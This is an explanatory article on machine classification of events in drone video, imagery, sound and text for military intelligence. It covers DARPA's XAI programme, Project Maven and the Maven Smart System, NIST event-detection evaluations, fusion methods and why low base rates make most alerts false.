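# Machine classification of events in video, images, sound and text for military intelligence, and how its results are explained

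## What intelligence analysts use machine classification for

Military intelligence analysts have more drone video, satellite images, intercepted sound and text than they can examine. Machine classification helps them decide what to look at first. A trained computer model picks out items that appear to contain something of interest, such as trucks loading cargo at a depot. The analyst still has to judge whether the model was right, what the activity means and whether anyone should act on it.

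The surplus dates back to at least 2017, when Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, described analysts who stared at video for 6 to 11 hours at a time and worked much as photographic interpreters had in the Second World War (AIwire, 2017). Satellites add to the load. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that he estimated one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take some 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. The Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

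Shanahan wanted to "let the machines do what machines do well" and leave the interpretation to people. The two tasks aren't fully separate, because an analyst who looks only at what a classifier has selected can't take the rest into account.

### Basic terms

A few clips from one depot are enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Something that happens at a place and time and involves people or objects | Soldiers load two trucks. Two parked trucks are only objects. |
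| Classifier | A trained model that assigns an item to a category, usually with a score | A model sorts clips into "loading" and "no loading". |
| Score | The number a classifier attaches to a category | One clip scores 0.93 for "loading". |
| Threshold | The score above which an item becomes an alert | The analyst's unit sets it at 0.8. |
| Alert | An item the system puts before an analyst because its score passed the threshold | The clip with the score of 0.93 appears in the analyst's queue. |
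| False alarm | An alert with no event behind it | The soldiers in the clip are washing the trucks. |
| Miss | An event that raised no alert | Soldiers load a truck at dusk, the clip scores 0.4 and nobody opens it. |
| Explanation | Information for a user about why the system produced a result, or when the user can rely on it | The display outlines the crates and the open tailgate, or a note warns that the model does badly in poor light. |

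A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the event took place only if someone has calibrated the classifier, which involves checking that about 93% of items with scores around 0.93 contain the event. Without that check, analysts can use the score to rank items against each other, but for little else.

An explanation gives the user evidence to check against the input. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, used a picture of a cat as an example. A conventional classifier returns the label "cat" and the figure 0.93. The system they hoped for would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, which a user can look for in the picture.

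### Four uses of a result

The same alert can be used to decide what to look at, support a report, nominate a target or approve a strike. These uses differ in who relies on the alert and what happens if it is wrong.

Sorting is the most modest use. The classifier sets the order in which analysts open items, or takes over routine work such as counting the vehicles in an image. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Missing an event may do much more harm, and the error is harder to notice because nobody is looking at the clips with low scores.

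An analyst who puts the item into a report relies on it more heavily. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes analysts who receive recommendations from an algorithm and must decide which ones deserve more resources and which ones to report as supporting evidence. Readers of the report may see the conclusion without the clip or the score, in which case a false alarm that the analyst missed looks like any other piece of evidence.

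Nominating a target means proposing a person, place or object for attack, so that others can review the proposal. Classification provides only a small part of the information needed. For example, a model may correctly recognise trucks being loaded at a depot, but analysts need other intelligence to establish whether the cargo is ammunition or flour, who owns the trucks, and who lives next to the depot.

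A commander with the authority to order a strike decides whether to approve it. The commander considers the nominated target, the weapons available, the position of friendly forces and the risk to civilians. There may be several steps between the original alert and this decision.

These uses involve separate decisions, but software can let a user make them in quick succession. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of its Maven Smart System, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a target that a model has detected, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects in one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That process was slow, but it put each detection in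 front of several people, although Stanley did not say how carefully any of them checked it.

### How the subject got its name

The phrase "heterogeneous, multimedia data", from DARPA's 2016 call, means a mix of video, still images, sound, text and structured records such as a table of vehicle movements. DARPA wanted test problems that combined video with other types of data and needed explanations "that are not obvious in the video alone". For instance, an analyst may learn little from a clip of trucks at a depot until they compare it with a delivery record.

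The call launched a research programme named Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI, with two test areas. One was classifying events of interest in this kind of mixed data. The other was autonomous systems, such as a simulated drone that learns to carry out missions through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. DARPA chose these areas because they applied two major branches of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning, to the military problems of intelligence analysis and autonomy, respectively.

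At a briefing for applicants on 11 August 2016, the programme's manager illustrated the intelligence task with a loading scene. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), show a system that searches a large collection, recommends an item captioned "Two trucks performing a loading activity" and explains why it recommended some items and not others. The analyst then decides which items to report or pursue.

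According to the view of AI behind the programme, early systems reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print out the steps they had taken. But they were expensive to build and failed on complex real-world problems. Models trained on data performed much better, but users could not read their internal representations in the same way. DARPA argued that an analyst needs to know why an algorithm has recommended an activity for investigation, and it listed several difficulties that explanations should ease, including false alarms.

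DARPA also assumed that accuracy and explainability pull against each other, with deep learning the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees near the opposite end. Gunning's slides present this as a chart with the label "notional". It drew an expectation and plotted no measurements. The programme's purpose was to find methods that escaped the trade-off, and DARPA proposed three ways of trying:

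- changing deep learning models so that they learn features a person can understand;
- using other kinds of model whose structure is easier to follow from the start;
- treating an existing model as a black box, experimenting with its inputs and outputs, and building a simpler approximation of it.

Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems, each with a model and an interface to deliver its explanations. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. Another team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA planned 18 months of demonstrations on problems the teams chose, then 30 months of comparative evaluations, including tests with users. The programme ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website of its software toolkit.

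Most of the early test problems did not use intelligence material. Gunning and Aha list pedestrian detection, questions about photographs and films, posts from Twitter and Facebook, and a set of cooking videos with text descriptions. A project at the University of California, Los Angeles, which analysed events across a network of video cameras, was one of the closer matches to intelligence work. Public data sets let outside researchers compare results, and most university teams probably could not have worked on classified footage. But the results carry over to intelligence analysis only in part, because people in cooking videos are not trying to hide and are not filmed from several kilometres up.

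### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon moved to put classifiers into service while DARPA's teams were still preparing to start. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo of 26 April from Deputy Secretary Bob Work, ordered a new team to help process drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to organise the labelling of data, obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them and fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day bursts. Work asked first for "object detection, classification, and alerts" and did not ask for explanations.

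The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* covered a talk that summer by the team's chief, Marine Corps Col. Drew Cukor. The immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He also said AI would complement the human operator and would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

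The 38 classes were classes of objects rather than events. A detector can find trucks without recognizing that they are being loaded. To recognize the loading, a person or a program has to follow the trucks, the people and the cargo over time. In the first version of Maven, analysts did most of this work.

Google was an early technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

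People often use "Maven" for two different things. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme, and the computer-vision models that detect objects are one part of it. The Maven Smart System is the software platform where most users see those models' detections, which are one of its many data feeds. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform with a group of technology companies through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon.

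The platform brings together drone video, several kinds of radar, signals intelligence, documents and other sources on one map. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing and validating the label. Much of the gain has little to do with classification. Cukor recalled in 2026 that before such tools, people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

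It is harder to say how much the system improves the work. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That is a large saving, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war. CSIS also writes that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but its figures cover only speed, output and staffing. Without rates of false alarms or misses, the claim about rigour remains an opinion.

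Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let the platform's users ask questions in ordinary language and work with documents, while other models examine video. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and identify patterns across time. That would bring the platform closer to recognising events, since a sequence of detections at one depot may amount to a loading operation. But if some of the detections are false alarms, a pattern that a language model finds in them may be false too, and the written summary may read just as smoothly as an accurate one.

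Most of what is public about this part of the system comes from Palantir's demonstrations and documents, and from a few officials. One official, whom Manson does not name, credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Until the spring of 2026, the platform's language model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic then refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of the model and dropped its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had by then agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but it was unclear whose models would replace Claude in Maven.

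### Growth in the United States and abroad

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. The war with Iran drove much of the increase. At the same conference, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

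Not all of these users are analysts who judge alerts. In September 2026 Stanley described new uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, and in October it opened the platform to all its commands, including the reserves. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operational work (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The user count is therefore a poor guide to how many people rely on a classifier's output when they write a report or propose a target.

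In 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for the system between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. A March 2026 memo placed the whole platform under the digital office and directed that it become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have since urged the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

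US allies have also sought this technology. On 25 March 2025, NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of a version named MSS NATO for the command that runs the alliance's operations, and planned to have it in use within 30 days. In September 2025, the British government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting. According to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, which records both agreements, the British government and Palantir had identified opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, but this was not money already committed.

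## Defining an event and training a classifier on several kinds of media

To build a classifier for an event, people first write a definition of the event, then collect and label examples. Software turns the pictures, sound and words in those examples into numbers, and a model learns which numbers go with the event. The trained model then gives each clip a score. If several kinds of media are available, people also have to decide how to combine them.

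A hypothetical intelligence unit has 100,000 clips filmed around several depots. Some clips have sound, and some come with text, such as messages intercepted at the same place and time. The unit wants to find every clip in which someone loads a vehicle.

### What counts as loading

Two people labelling a few hundred clips for the event "loading a vehicle" could easily disagree about what counts. The event might include a soldier throwing a rucksack into a jeep, a forklift lifting a pallet onto a truck, ten men climbing into the back of a truck, or a vehicle taking on fuel through a hose. If the labellers disagree about these cases, the classifier will learn from conflicting labels.

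The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, runs public tests of software that detects events in video. Its tests need definitions strict enough to score against. NIST (2019) defined loading as an object moving from a person to a vehicle. The event starts two seconds before the person extends the cargo towards the vehicle. It ends when the cargo is inside and the person has let go. If something blocks the view, it ends when the camera shows that they have let go. Fiddling with the cargo on the way is part of the loading. Kitware, the company that labelled the video for later tests, kept this definition under the name "person_loads_vehicle".

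The timing rules give each event an agreed start and end, which evaluators need to judge whether the software has found it. NIST accepted a detection as correct only if the software identified the right activity and the detection overlapped with a labelled instance, normally by at least a second.

This definition suits a car park better than a depot. Read literally, it includes a shopper putting a bag in a car but may leave out the forklift, since the pallet does not move from a person to the truck. The invented unit therefore needs its own definition, and decides to include cargo that people or machines move into or onto a vehicle and to exclude passengers and fuel. Another unit might reasonably decide the opposite, so an analyst who sees "loading" on an alert should be able to look up what it covers.

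### The event kit

NIST dealt with the same problem on a larger scale in its Multimedia Event Detection evaluations, which ran from 2010 to 2017 as part of TRECVID, its annual series of video search tests. People may search video for almost anything, and nobody can build a detector for every event in advance. NIST's *TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection 2010 Evaluation* therefore set the more general task of finding all the clips in a collection that contain an event, given a description of the event that a person could also use. Systems could use the picture and the sound, but not titles or tags written by people. The three events in the pilot were making a cake, batting a run and assembling a shelter.

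*TRECVID 2012* (Over, Fiscus and colleagues, 2013) defines an event as a complex activity that occurs at a specific place and time, involves people interacting with other people or objects, consists of several related actions, and is directly observable. The last condition excludes an activity's purpose, such as resupplying a unit at the front.

Each team received an "event kit" for every event. *Creating HAVIC* (Strassel, Morris and colleagues, 2012) includes the kit for "Getting a vehicle unstuck", which is about the closest these evaluations came to a depot's work. The right-hand column below shows what the invented unit might write.

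| Part of the kit | Getting a vehicle unstuck | Loading a vehicle (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One or more people work to free a stuck vehicle, with or without a motor | People or machines move cargo into or onto a vehicle |
| Explanation of terms | A stuck vehicle can't move, or can move only within a small area, because of mud, snow, its angle or obstacles | Cargo includes crates, pallets and loose equipment, but not passengers or fuel |
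| Typical evidence | A driver and perhaps helpers or a second vehicle; chaining, pulling and skidding; spinning tyres and engine noise | An open tailgate; people carrying crates; a forklift; a reversing alarm; a message that mentions a load |
| Example videos | A few clips that show the event | A few clips from different depots, by day and at dusk |

The typical evidence is only a guide, because a clip may show the event without any spinning tyres, and tyres may also spin when nobody is stuck. This is obvious to a human reader, but a classifier has to learn it from examples.

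### Collecting and labelling examples

The examples for NIST's evaluations came from HAVIC, the Heterogeneous Audio Visual Internet Collection. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a research data centre in Philadelphia, proposed 164 events, and NIST chose 75 of them. More than 60 people, called data scouts, then searched video websites for suitable clips. In one session a scout might have to find ten videos of people making a cake and 25 "background" videos that contained none of the events.

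When a clip seemed to match an event, the scout had to decide whether it was a true instance or a near miss. To count as a true instance, the clip had to contain enough evidence that the event had happened, though it didn't have to show every step, and a reasonable viewer would have to conclude that the event had happened. In the invented search, a truck with its tailgate down and crates beside it would be a near miss if nobody moved the crates. Near misses are among the most useful examples because they resemble the event in everything except the part that defines it.

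Strassel and colleagues expected labellers to disagree about some clips even after two weeks of training, and accepted this. For example, labellers might disagree about whether someone who butters a slice of bread, folds it in half and eats it has made a sandwich. Strassel and colleagues thought that agreement was usually high but had not measured it. This matters because a test can't show that a classifier is more accurate than the labels used to score it. The invented unit could avoid the problem with little work by having two people label the same few hundred clips, counting the disagreements and rewriting the parts of the definition that cause the most disagreement.

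Missing labels are harder to notice than disputed ones. The scouts did not check every clip against every event, and the consortium added some events after the collection had begun, so some HAVIC clips show an event but lack its label. In training, such a clip is treated as a negative example, which teaches the classifier to reject real instances of the event. In testing, a correct alert on such a clip is scored as a false alarm.

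In 2014, NIST prepared new footage for a separate test on airport surveillance video, and the first version of its answer key missed about a third of the events in the final version. *TRECVID 2014* (Over, Fiscus and colleagues, 2016) reports that NIST first asked a few earlier participants to run their software on the footage. Reviewers checked about 3,300 possible events and confirmed some 600. After the teams submitted their results, reviewers checked another 2,600 candidates and found about 300 more events. The final answer key would still be missing any event that none of the systems flagged.

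The way people find examples also affects what the classifier learns. HAVIC's scouts found events by typing words into search engines, which favours clips whose owners had named the event and probably filmed it on purpose. An archive of drone video has no titles to search. Loading may take up only a few seconds in an hour of footage, and the rarer the event, the more hours someone has to watch to find one example.

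Another option is to stage the event. In the data set behind NIST's more recent tests, more than 100 actors carry out activities at an urban training centre. Staging provides many examples of rare events, with a record of when and where each one happened. But NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* lists 328 hours of public video from ground cameras and only 4.2 hours from drones.

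### From pictures, sound and words to features

A classifier works on features, which are numbers that software computes from the raw material. For a long time, engineers designed these features by hand. In a typical method for still frames, software found small distinctive patches, such as the corner of a crate, and matched each one to the closest entry in a large catalogue of standard patches. It then counted how often each entry appeared, and the classifier used these counts as the frame's features.

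A single frame can't show whether two soldiers are putting a crate into a truck or taking it out. To tell which, the software needs motion features, which record how points in the picture move from one frame to the next. NIST treats loading and unloading as separate activities, and the direction of movement may be the only visible difference between them.

Software cuts a sound recording into short windows and measures how much energy each contains at different frequencies. A reversing alarm and a diesel engine produce quite different patterns. Speech recognition transcribes what people say, and optical character recognition reads text visible in the picture, such as a number plate or the marking on a crate. Both make mistakes, and the classifier cannot detect when a word in the transcript is wrong.

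A system can conveniently compute a clip's features once, when the clip arrives, and store them. An analyst may think of a new event months later, when processing the whole archive again would take too much computing. From 2012 on, NIST tested this situation by announcing some events only after the teams had processed the test collection, so the teams had to search for those events with the features they had already stored.

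In 2014 a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon used 2,432 processor cores to process the collection, while the University of Amsterdam's team used 16. With ten example videos for each event, the Amsterdam system scored only about 16% lower. It might therefore suit a unit with a few servers at a forward base.

In another NIST task that year, which involved finding a particular person, object or place, nearly all systems still used hand-designed features, but several teams had begun to experiment with convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from labelled images. These networks have since replaced most of the hand-designed methods, and newer kinds of network have replaced many of the convolutional ones.

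### Training, and learning the wrong thing

In the simplest kind of classifier, training means finding a weight for each feature. The classifier multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is the constant. Training software starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It trains a neural network the same way, but the network has many layers of weights, and the early layers produce features for the later ones.

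The classifier uses whatever separates the labelled clips, because nothing in this procedure directs it towards the event itself. Suppose the invented unit takes all its examples of loading from one depot's loading bay and its background clips from nearby roads. A classifier that learns to recognise the bay will get nearly all of these clips right. But it will also raise an alert whenever a truck parks in the bay, and it may miss trucks that soldiers load in a forest.

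Software tends to recognise places more easily than actions, which makes this mistake more likely. Until 2018, one of NIST's search tasks was to find a specific person in a specific location. *TRECVID 2019* (2020) reports that when the task changed to finding a specific person doing a specific action, both the best and the average results were far below those of earlier years.

Writing an exclusion into an event's definition doesn't ensure that systems will apply it. One of the events in NIST's 2016 evaluation was "crossing a barrier", and the event kit stated that children escaping from cribs did not count. Many of the clips that systems ranked highest showed this. The systems had found people climbing over barriers, which is a reasonable reading of the event's name, but had not applied the exclusion.

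The best remedy is to choose the comparison clips carefully, for example by adding clips of the same bay with trucks that nobody is loading, so that the bay no longer separates the two groups. For testing, the unit should keep back all the clips from at least one depot. A random selection from every depot would put the same walls, gates and trucks in both the training and the test clips, and the results would look better than they should. NIST's material for 2014 included a related check, a practice set in which every clip without an event showed the outside of a city building. A classifier that had learned to associate an event with city streets would produce many false alarms on that set.

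### Early and late fusion

Once each medium has its own features, the unit can combine information from the media before or after classification. In early fusion, it joins the features into one list and trains a single classifier on all of them. In late fusion, it trains a separate classifier for each medium and combines their scores.

Early fusion lets the classifier learn from combinations of features from different media. A reversing alarm is common at any depot, and so is a man carrying a crate. If the alarm stops and the man walks towards the truck a few seconds later, the two together are more informative than either alone. However, a longer list of features generally requires more training examples, and the media have to be aligned in time. A clip without sound also lacks some of the features, and the classifier may not be able to handle the missing values.

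Late fusion is easier to build and maintain. The unit can replace the sound classifier without changing the others, train each classifier on whatever examples exist for its medium, and see how much each contributed to the result. But late fusion discards the detail within each medium before combining the results, so it can't connect the moment the alarm stopped with the moment the man started walking. A given score also needs to mean the same thing from every classifier. If the video classifier gives nearly everything 0.7 or more and the sound classifier rarely goes above 0.4, an average of the two is hard to interpret.

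The invented unit uses late fusion with a weight of 0.5 for video, 0.2 for sound and 0.3 for text. Its threshold is 0.6. One clip, which does show soldiers loading a truck, scores 0.8 on video, 0.3 on sound and 0.6 on text. The result depends on whether the text is available and, if it isn't, on how the software handles the missing score.

| Situation | Calculation | Fused score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
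| All three media | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.64 | Yes |
| No text, counted as zero | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.46 | No |
| No text, other weights scaled up | (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ÷ 0.7 | 0.66 | Yes |

Counting the missing text as zero treats the lack of a message as strong evidence that nobody loaded the truck. But the soldiers may not have used a radio, or nobody may have intercepted their message. The system then misses the loading, even though the event and the picture are the same, because of a decision a programmer may have made without thinking about it.

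Scaling up the other weights isn't always safe, though. Suppose another clip scores 0.8 on video but only 0.1 on both sound and text. With all three media, its fused score is 0.45 and no alert appears. If the sound and text are lost, the score rises to 0.8 and the clip goes to the analyst, even though the system has less information. A better approach is to include incomplete clips in the training data and check the error rates separately for each combination of media. The alert should also show which media went into the score.

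### How accurate the systems were

Seventeen teams took part in NIST's 2012 test, which used 98,118 internet clips (about 3,700 hours of video) and 20 events that the teams knew in advance, such as birthday parties, parades and changing a vehicle's tyre. Averaged over the events, the ten best systems missed between 21% and 36% of the clips that contained the event and raised false alarms on 0.9% to 3.4% of those that did not, according to Over and colleagues. Of the ten, Carnegie Mellon University's system had the fewest misses and the most false alarms, while a European system named AXES had the most misses and the fewest false alarms.

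In a collection of this size, a false alarm rate of 3.4% means more than 3,000 wrongly flagged clips for a single event. Part of the difference between the teams came from where they set their thresholds, so these figures alone do not show that one system was better at recognising events.

The systems did about as well on events that NIST announced late. Teams received five new event kits two weeks before their results were due. The nine best systems missed between 20% and 33% of the clips with the event, although one of them raised false alarms on 12% of the clips without it. This was encouraging for analysts, who often can't say in advance what they will need to find.

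Having few examples was a more serious problem. When teams trained with only ten clips of an event and ten related clips instead of the full kit, their miss rates rose by an average of 72% and their false alarm rates by an average of 58%, excluding one team. With a 72% increase, a system that had missed 25% of events would miss 43%.

In 2014 NIST doubled the collection to about 200,000 clips. By then it was using average precision, which measures how well a system ranks the clips. Each clip that contains the event gets a score, which is the share of correct clips in the ranked list from the top down to and including that clip. Average precision is the mean of these scores over all the clips that contain the event. If there are two such clips and the system ranks them first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2, or 0.75. NIST multiplied this figure by 100 and averaged it over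 the events.

Carnegie Mellon's results show how much the number of examples mattered:

| What the system received | Events known in advance | Events announced late |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the event kit only | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Text and a set of background clips | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Text, background clips and 10 examples | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| Text, background clips and 100 examples | 32.3 | 35.3 |

These results were strong for the time. With text alone, the university's score on known events was nearly three times that of the closest competitor. But going from 10 examples to 100 made a larger difference than going from none to 10, and while 100 examples of a birthday party are easy to find, a unit that wants to detect the loading of a particular missile might have only three.

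The 2012 and 2014 figures use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. However, Over and colleagues tracked results for the same ten events over time under the ten-example condition, and every team in that comparison improved. They also found that average precision was more than 40% higher on a smaller sample of the 2014 collection, mainly because a larger share of its clips contained the events. A score on one collection is therefore a poor predictor of the score on another where the event is rarer.

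### From internet clips to continuous video

NIST ended the multimedia evaluations after 2017 because interest had declined. By then it had also spent ten years testing event detection on airport surveillance video, where progress was slower. In 2012 the systems were getting better at finding people who ran, met or embraced, but they still performed much worse than humans. They also still had difficulty with events that combined a person and an object, such as putting something down.

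The surveillance work continued from 2018 as Activities in Extended Video (ActEV), which supported a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its setting is closer to an intelligence analyst's because nobody has chosen the clips for what they contain, the cameras are often far away, and several activities may happen at once in different parts of the picture.

Godil, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video*, report the results of ten teams on 140 hours of video and 37 activities, one of which was a person loading a vehicle. NIST ran the software on its own computers so that no team could look at the test video. It then measured the share of events each system missed at different levels of false alarms and took the average:

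error = (1/a) ∫₀ᵃ P_miss(x) dx, with a = 0.2

P_miss(x) is the share of events missed when false detections take up a fraction x of the time in which the activity is not happening. The average covers values of x up to 0.2, which is a generous allowance for false detections. An error of 0 is perfect.

Averaged over the ten teams, the error was 0.252 for a person riding a bicycle and 0.655 for a person loading a vehicle, meaning that the systems missed about two thirds of the loading events on average over that range. Only three of the 37 activities were harder: closing the door of a building, abandoning a package and stealing an object. A person on a bicycle has a distinctive shape the whole time they are in view, while loading may be a brief movement partly hidden behind the vehicle. The averages include some weak systems. Over all the activities, the teams' errors ranged from 0.365 to 0.629.

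These results are from 2020 and don't show what current models can do. Later rounds don't update the results for loading. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) describes a version based on the same staged data set, and in 2024 NIST was still using the 2022 test video, with a list of 20 activities that no longer included loading. The main measure had become the share of events missed at an average of one false alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day for one camera running day and night.

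### Assembling an event from parts

The methods described so far detect an event within a single clip. But any one source may contain only part of the evidence of a military operation, such as a photograph of trucks, a line in a news report or a radio message about fuel. In the late 2010s DARPA started two programmes to combine such evidence from different sources.

The first, Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA), dealt with sources that contradict each other. Software extracts people, places, objects and events from text, speech, images and video and converts them into a common form, so that a truck in a photograph can be linked to a truck in a report if they appear to be the same one. It then builds several competing accounts of what happened, each with its supporting evidence. In the invented case, the trucks at the depot might have taken on ammunition in one account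 and food in another. Keeping both accounts shows a disagreement that a single fused score would hide. The method depends heavily on whether the links are correct and the sources are independent.

The second programme was Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas (KAIROS). A schema is a template for a complex event, with its usual steps, their order and the roles of those involved. A schema for resupply might have empty trucks arriving at a depot, soldiers loading them, and the trucks leaving and then arriving somewhere else. If the software finds the first, third and fourth steps, it can infer that the second probably happened too and show analysts where to look for evidence. Because a template describes what normally happens, an inferred step may not have occurred, and reports must not present it as observed. An opponent who knows the usual pattern can also imitate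 it.

Both approaches rely on detectors for the individual parts, and combining the detectors is harder than it may appear. In 2012 NIST asked teams to find video shots that contained two things at once, such as a dog and an indoor setting. A simple comparison system that looked only for the first of the two came third.

### Models trained on several media together

Today a unit would probably start with a general model already trained on very large amounts of images, video and text, rather than build separate classifiers for video, sound and text. It would either ask the model about the clips directly or train it further on a few examples.

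One family of these models learns to match pictures with descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is the best-known early example. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both so that an image ends up close to its own caption and far from the captions of other images. For image i and caption j, with s(i, j) as the similarity of their two lists, the model's estimate that they belong together is:

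p(j | i) = e^(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(i, k)/τ)

The sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ controls how much weight the closest match gets. To use the model as a classifier, an analyst writes descriptions such as "soldiers loading crates onto a truck" and "a parked truck", and the software checks which is closer to each frame. The analyst needs no examples of loading. This is the text-only condition that most teams found hard in 2014, and it is now an ordinary way to search.

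In a second family of systems, which includes Google's Gemini models, a language model processes the video itself. Software converts sampled frames, and in some systems sound, into lists of numbers that the model processes alongside the words of a question. An analyst can ask whether anyone loads a vehicle, when the loading starts and what they put in. The model combines the media internally and can relate a spoken word to an object in a particular frame. This resembles early fusion, except that most of the learning happened long before anyone defined the event. Each medium's contribution is much harder to see than in a weighted sum.

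The software can miss short events and small objects, which matters for intelligence work. To save computing time, it usually examines only some of the frames. If it takes one every ten seconds, it may skip a three-second loading movement. It may also shrink the picture. A truck 40 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide is only about 9 pixels long once the frame is shrunk to 448 pixels wide, and a crate beside it almost disappears. Sampling more frames and cutting the picture into tiles helps, but the extra computing time is large for 100,000 clips.

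A high score on a general video test is weak evidence that a model will perform well on drone footage of a depot, for the same reason that DARPA's results with cooking videos only partly carried over. The hypothetical unit would still need several hundred labelled clips of its own, including near misses and clips from a depot that it had kept out of any further training.

The model would also still need the event kit. If an analyst asks only for "loading", the model uses the word's usual meaning in its training data, which may well include loading passengers and fuel. The analyst can paste the unit's definition of loading, including its exclusions, into the question, but should then check that the model applies them.

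A model of the second kind outputs text. To get a score, the unit can prompt it for a number between 0 and 1 or use the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Either score needs calibration, like any other.

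## Choosing when the system raises an alert

Whichever kind of model it uses, the invented unit has 100,000 scores and must choose a threshold, the score at which an analyst opens the clip. A lower threshold finds more events but adds false alarms. The choice depends mostly on how rare the event is and how the harm from a missed event compares with the harm from a false alarm.

### Why most alerts can be false

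Suppose 100 of the 100,000 invented clips show someone loading a vehicle, which is a base rate of 0.1%. The classifier finds 90% of these clips and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Those are good error rates: even the best systems in NIST's 2012 test missed about twice as large a share of the events. But most of the alerts are false:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
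- share of alerts that are right: 90 ÷ (90 + 999) = 8.3%

Analysts need about 36 hours to check the 1,089 alerts at two minutes each, and they spend 33 of those hours on clips in which nobody loads anything.

This happens because clips without the event outnumber clips with it by 999 to 1, so even 1% of them is a large number. If b is the base rate, h the share of events the classifier finds and f its false alarm rate, then:

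share of alerts that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The table applies the same invented classifier to collections of 100,000 clips with different base rates.

| Clips with the event | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |

A vendor that tests this classifier on a collection where one clip in ten shows loading can truthfully report that 91% of its alerts are right, but the unit that buys it will find that only 8% of the alerts it raises there are right. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The classifier is right about 99.0% of the invented clips, but a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of them.

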